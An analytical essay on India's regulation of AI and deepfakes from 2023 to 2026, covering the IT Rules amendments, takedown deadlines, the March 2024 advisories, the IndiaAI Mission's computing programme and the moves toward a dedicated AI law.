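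The ministry justified the tighter rules by pointing to the growing availability of generative AI tools and their potential use for misinformation, impersonation and election manipulation, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt Proposes Tweaks In IT Rules; Moots Labelling, Markers For AI-Generated Content*. The government did eventually tighten the rules, as Chandrasekhar had warned, but by then he had been out of office for more than a year, and the ministry did not give platforms' disregard for the 2023 advisory as its reason.

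### The rules of February 2026

The ministry notified the final amendments on 10 February 2026 and they took effect on 20 February, leaving companies ten days to prepare, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). The ministry had softened parts of its draft. It dropped a requirement that labels cover 10% of the visible area and asked only that they be "prominent". Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026) reported that the definition covers AI-made or altered content that appears real, but excludes routine editing and accessibility improvements. That change was sensible because phones now apply AI to many ordinary photographs.

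The time limits, by contrast, became stricter. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to comply with court orders and government notices about any kind of unlawful content. Rule 4(4), which had asked large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools, also changed. Sinha (2026) explains in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that these platforms must now use such tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under a government notice. Neither change is limited to deepfakes, which had been the justification for tightening the rules.

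On 30 March 2026 the ministry published another draft, which would strengthen its advisories by making compliance with them, and with its clarifications and guidelines, a condition of safe harbour. Until then, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*. If that is right, the warning in the December 2023 advisory was weaker than it sounded, because a platform risked losing safe harbour for breaking the IT Rules but not for ignoring the extra steps the ministry had added. In August an official said the ministry might bring this provision into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

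### Vaishnaw's "techno-legal" approach

Vaishnaw later gave a rationale for the rules that neither minister had offered in 2023. In a speech shortly before the October 2025 draft, covered by NDTV's *India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon* (2025), he said that "the world of AI cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" and that a technical solution had to go with it. He said this combination would be more effective than the approach of the European Union, "where they simply focus on regulating things", and that India's bias was towards innovation. He also wanted to leave room for harmless uses, and praised a video that showed political leaders as children.

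As an example of a technical solution, he cited a detector from the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, which he said could spot deepfakes with over 90% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the videos it flags could be real if deepfakes are rare. Suppose users upload a million videos, 1% of them are deepfakes, and the detector is right 90% of the time about both real and fake videos. It will catch 9,000 of the 10,000 deepfakes but also flag 99,000 of the 990,000 real videos, so about eleven of every twelve flagged videos will be real. A platform could still use the detector to choose videos for human review, but using it to remove or label videos automatically would cause many mistakes.

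Labels avoid some of this difficulty because the software that makes the content can mark it from the start. On 20 February 2026, as the new rules took effect, Vaishnaw called watermarking "essential", taking up an idea Modi had raised at the 2023 summit. But labels work best when people are willing to use them. Someone making a fraudulent video can choose a tool that adds no mark and make a false declaration when uploading it, so platforms must still rely on detection in the cases that matter most.

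The contrast with Europe was also exaggerated. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works on video evidence, counted Article 50 of the EU's AI Act among the precedents for India's draft, along with California's transparency law and a framework Brazil was still developing. Article 50 combines a legal duty with a technical measure by requiring providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-detectable form.

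Vaishnaw said at the same briefing that he had "not found anyone who has opposed" labelling and that three countries, unnamed in the quoted remarks, wanted a framework like India's, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. He may have been close to right about the general idea of labels, but the details were more contested, and WITNESS had proposed rewording the draft's definition of synthetic content. "I think we need a stronger regulation on deepfakes," Vaishnaw said at the AI Impact Summit that week, only days after the ministry had notified the new rules, according to Free Press Journal's *India in Talks With Social Media Platforms on Age-Based Restrictions* (2026).

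### Free expression and the three-hour limit

Most of the criticism has been about speed. Three hours leaves little time for a person to decide whether a video is a deepfake, a parody or a real recording that a politician dislikes. Platforms may therefore let software decide, or remove whatever an official asks them to. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, sets out this objection and adds that small companies will struggle with the cost of moderation, detection and permanent identifiers. Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a video had gone viral. That is a strong argument for a three-hour limit on faked sexual videos or false messages on polling day, which do most of their harm within hours, but a much weaker one for applying the same limit to every kind of unlawful content.

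Critics also object to who can order platforms to block or remove content. In 2015, the Supreme Court upheld section 69A of the IT Act, India's main blocking power, because it was limited to narrow grounds and required written reasons and a chance for the affected speaker to be heard. Sinha argues that the government has since built a parallel system around Rule 3(1)(d) without those protections. Central and state agencies, including police officers, can send platforms notices under this rule, and their notices listed about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026. The draft on binding advisories would give the executive more power. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) warned that ordinary users who comment on current affairs would also have to follow a "Code of Ethics". The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, called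 the power to issue binding instruments sweeping, according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026).

Meta's figures now offer some evidence of what the rules do in practice. The company restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. It attributes the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to more government orders. The figures do not show how many of the items were deepfakes or how many were restricted by mistake.

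Between September and November, Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes posted by the youth wing of the opposition Congress party. According to the party's petition to the Delhi High Court, the posts' one common feature "is the photograph or the name of Shri Rahul Gandhi", the opposition leader. If the petition is accurate, the filter blocks more than exact copies of unlawful posts. Yet someone who crops or re-edits a deepfake may escape a rule that covers only identical files.

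The legal news site LiveLaw brought its own challenge after losing two Instagram reels about Supreme Court hearings, and the court issued notice on 19 November, LiveLaw (2026) reported. Meta opposed the Congress petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned that case until 18 January 2027. The ministry has asked platforms to show affected users the takedown notices behind a removal, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This would help people learn who ordered a removal and why, but the request came in an advisory and does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

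## Regulation that would not stifle innovation

Chandrasekhar made two remarks to reporters on 3 November 2023 that seem at first to conflict. "We have always argued that innovation must not get ahead of regulation," he said, according to The Hans India's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework on AI risks* (2023). He also said India had proposed at Bletchley that nobody should demonise technology "to a point that we regulate it out of existence".

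Chandrasekhar's two remarks are compatible if he meant that rules against harming users should already apply when a product arrives, while companies stay free to develop it. Taken literally, the first remark would stop a company from releasing any new kind of product until the government had written rules for it, which is hard to reconcile with the second remark in a field that changes as fast as AI. For example, under the literal reading, a startup that built a chatbot to answer medical questions would have to wait for a rule on medical chatbots. Under the milder reading, it could launch at once but would have to answer for the consequences if the chatbot told a diabetic to stop taking insulin.

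His other statements support the milder reading. In an interview with NDTV around 30 May 2023, he said India would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm and not follow some other countries". The aim was to keep AI from harming users on the internet, "whether it is misinformation or any kind of harm".

However, a test based on harm often works too late. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) quotes a legal expert who wanted rules based on risk instead, "because the harm has already occurred" by the time a harm-based rule applies. Prosecution may be enough for a misleading advertisement, but it is a poor remedy for a fatal medical error. Liability can also discourage innovation, since a small company may shelve a product if it cannot predict what a court would hold it liable for.

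The second remark rules out very little regulation. A government could license every powerful AI model and still truthfully say that it had not regulated AI out of existence. Even the European Union's AI Act, which Indian ministers often cited as a contrast, sorts systems into four levels of risk and bans only those in the highest.

Vaishnaw's position at the time is harder to quote. PTI's report of his 11 December briefing, in Deccan Herald's *GPAI* (2023), says India's approach "has been one of balancing innovation and regulation", but does not attribute the statement to him. The Tribune did attribute similar words to Vaishnaw, and he used nearly the same phrase in 2026, so PTI probably described his view correctly.

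### India's policy in 2023

The government told Parliament in April 2023 that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Around the same time, MeitY published an outline of a new Digital India Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". The two positions are compatible if the government meant to leave AI's growth alone and control only its dangerous uses. Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers and other specialists, instead attribute the difference to disagreement within the government. MeitY preferred a light touch, while another official involved in AI policy thought the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks.

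The Digital India Act would have replaced the Information Technology Act of 2000, which, as Chandrasekhar pointed out, does not contain the word "internet". The proposals covered the dominance of large platforms, age limits for addictive technology, fake news, spy-camera glasses, and the definition and regulation of emerging technologies. Outlook Business' *Digital India Act Unlikely To Be In Place Before Next General Election* (2023) reported that in December 2023 Chandrasekhar said a draft was ready but would probably not become law before the 2024 election. He explained that Modi insisted on extensive consultation for every digital law, and there was no time left for it. When GPAI met, the government therefore had no new law to enforce the "user harm" test and could rely only on the IT Rules and the threat of amending them.

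At the same event, Chandrasekhar said India did not want to demonise AI by "solely viewing it through the prism of safety and trust". Six months earlier, he had promised to regulate it through the prism of user harm. The statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerned regulation and the later one AI policy as a whole, but his emphasis had clearly shifted towards AI's benefits.

A week after the summit, Business Standard reported that experts hoped India would follow the EU with specific standards and regulations for AI. Lawyers were divided, according to Mohanty and Sahu. Some thought the rush to draft laws was unnecessary, because only a few issues needed new rules and existing law could deal with the rest. Others wanted a separate AI law to address the unintended harm that systems might cause as their use spread across the country.

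The second camp had a good point about liability, because it was unclear whether AI companies count as intermediaries. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the IT Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. But Parliament could fix this by amending the IT Act, without passing a comprehensive AI law. By late 2024, MeitY was considering an amendment because it would take less time than the Digital India Act.

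None of the industry representatives interviewed supported a standalone AI law, and most of the industry believed that strict rules would stifle innovation. One scholar called this argument a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. The effect depends largely on the rule. A costly licence favours companies that can afford lawyers, whereas a clear rule on liability may help a startup find customers and investors.

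### Computing power and datasets

The ministers also promised to help innovation directly. In a Mint interview published on 14 December 2023 and quoted by afaqs, Chandrasekhar said India had lacked "real, cutting-edge, scaled AI compute" and well-organised datasets. He said both were part of a programme "that we'll launch on January 10". Inc42's *Centre To Launch India AI Programme Soon, Says MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar* (2023) gave an earlier launch date of 11 December, citing a Business Standard report.

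The government missed the January date too. On 15 January, Chandrasekhar wrote that it was still "designing" the mission. Eight days later, according to *India AI Programme*, a PTI report on Rediff, he said the ministry would take the proposal to the cabinet. The cabinet approved it on 7 March, eight weeks after the promised launch.

The approved budget was large by Indian standards. The government allocated over Rs 10,300 crore (about $1.3 billion; a crore is ten million) to the IndiaAI Mission over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024). A later Bureau document gives the exact figure as Rs 10,371.92 crore. The government had spent Rs 1,218 crore in eight years on its National Supercomputing Mission, so the IndiaAI Mission would spend nearly 14 times as much per year if it used its full budget.

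Computing power is the largest of the mission's seven areas. For this area, the cabinet planned more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The government's working groups had recommended 24,500 in January.

On 6 March 2025, Vaishnaw launched a portal for renting computing power and a platform for datasets and models, AIKosha, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India’s AI Ambitions*. That was almost 14 months after the launch date Chandrasekhar had given in the Mint interview.

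The programme grew well beyond its original target. By February 2026 it offered more than 38,000 GPUs at Rs 65 per GPU-hour, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). A startup renting 64 of them around the clock for 30 days would use 46,080 GPU-hours and pay about Rs 3 million, or under $50,000. The programme is close to the shared infrastructure that Vaishnaw had proposed to GPAI, but it serves Indian users.

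Vaishnaw announced in February that the government would add 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks". Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, published after the summit, still described that expansion as under way. In October Vaishnaw spoke of a first tender for 5,000 GPUs under a five-year supply agreement, but he did not connect it to the 20,000 in the remarks quoted.

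The mission also shortlisted 12 teams to build Indian foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). Four developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Socket, presented theirs at the February summit. Construction World reports that these models beat leading international ones on some regional benchmarks, especially for understanding documents. That is useful in a country with so many languages, but it does not make them equal to the best foreign models in general ability. In January, Singal (2026) observed in *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety* that overseas companies still built and controlled most of the foundation models and cloud infrastructure behind AI.

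The datasets are harder to judge. AIKosha provides speech models for languages such as Bengali and Malayalam, resources for health and agriculture, and a sandbox for experiments. Chandrasekhar had promised datasets that were "legal, diverse, high-quality and curated", but AIKosha's existence does not show that its contents meet that description. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told DW that the government's later AI guidelines did not explain how it would make data more usable or easier to share.

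### The advisories of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, six days before the cabinet approved this support for AI developers and weeks before a general election, MeitY told platforms to get the government's permission to release unreliable or under-tested AI models. Someone had recently posted an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot to the question "Is Modi a fascist?", according to *Belling The AI Cat* in the newsletter Deepfake Watch.

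The Gemini answer raised a different problem from the previous autumn's deepfakes because the text came from the company's own model rather than from a user. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the answer prompted the advisory. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory had not been MeitY's idea and resulted from another agency's influence.

IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, compared this advisory with the one that replaced it two weeks later. The main differences, and one rule that survived, were these:

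| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untested or unreliable AI models | Explicit government permission before release on the "Indian Internet" | No permission, but a label warning that output may be fallible or unreliable |
| Report to the ministry | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Elections | A ban on letting AI threaten the electoral process | Kept |
| Who may face prosecution | Intermediaries and platforms | Intermediaries, platforms and users |

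The first version also suggested a pop-up warning users that a model could be wrong, required labels on AI output that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, and directed platforms not to let AI discriminate. The ministry presented these measures as a continuation of its December 2023 advisory on deepfakes, but that advisory had mostly restated existing duties, and the permission requirement was new.

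Critics objected to the advisory's vague wording. According to IAPP, it did not define "untested" or "Indian Internet". Every chatbot sometimes gives false answers, so a cautious lawyer could have concluded that they were all "unreliable" and needed permission. Experts also warned that requiring permission would stifle startups and other companies working on AI.

Chandrasekhar responded on X that the advisory applied only to significant or large platforms and not to startups. But the advisory itself did not make this distinction, and a post on a minister's personal account had doubtful legal force, so startups would have had to decide which to follow. The exemption would have spared small developers much of the burden of complying, but it did not fit well with the advisory's purpose, since an under-tested model from a small company can also mislead voters.

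The permission requirement followed Chandrasekhar's first remark of November almost literally, because it would have required government approval before a product's release. It conflicted with the milder reading that made his two remarks consistent, under which developers could release a model and would answer for any harm. The advisory also demanded immediate compliance, which was inconsistent with what he had said about the Digital India Act. He had accepted a long delay to that law because Modi wanted extensive consultation.

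MeitY withdrew the requirement after 14 days, about when the first status reports would have been due. That limited the damage to startups, and the replacement advisory came much closer to the "user harm" test. It required platforms to ensure that people could not use their AI tools to produce or share content unlawful under the IT Rules or other laws. IAPP considered this a fairly balanced way to combine user safety with innovation. But the replacement also applied more broadly, to almost everyone who built or offered AI in India. Mohanty and Sahu reported that the replacement was still in force in November 2024.

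### From voluntary guidelines to a possible law

The government next tried a much lighter approach. In January 2025, a committee under its principal scientific adviser published draft AI governance guidelines that combined broad principles with voluntary commitments from developers. According to Deepfake Watch, the Internet Freedom Foundation argued that principles achieve little without binding rules, while the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and IBM, warned that vague commitments could cause confusion if nobody defined each company's responsibilities.

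MeitY released the final guidelines on 5 November 2025. They recommend that companies assess risks, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain about harm from AI. They leave enforcement to existing regulators and laws, and state that India does not need a general AI law "at this stage". The Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), describes their purpose as supporting responsible use "without stifling innovation".

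That title overstates what the guidelines do. According to the same summary, they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, so a developer can release a high-risk system unless another law or regulator prevents it. Singal noted that India had yet to decide how to test such systems or who would be liable when an automated decision harmed the public.

Even voluntary rules cost companies money to follow. An executive at the Indian AI company Fractal told Singal that safety tests and audits would raise costs, but expected the mission's subsidised GPUs and shared datasets to offset some of this. This is probably the best argument for the government's combination of policies, since public money can help companies do safety work they could not otherwise afford.

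Within seven months, Vaishnaw had moved towards legislation. "I do think there is a requirement for a new law," he said in June 2026, because AI had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. He added that the government would "balance innovation and regulation in a manner that innovation keeps happening" while citizens stayed safe (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). In early July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, agreed that the time had "probably" come for separate legislation but would not give a date (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

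On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that it would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. He repeated his "techno-legal" argument and said industry had to take "the primary responsibility" for the risks. By 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he was saying that those risks now justified a law, but he had loosened the deadline to "the coming weeks". He did not explain what had changed since December 2025, when the government told Parliament that no such law was needed yet.

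The consultation paper was four weeks overdue on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments. New models were arriving before the government had published even a discussion of the rules for them, which is almost exactly the problem Chandrasekhar had warned about in November 2023.
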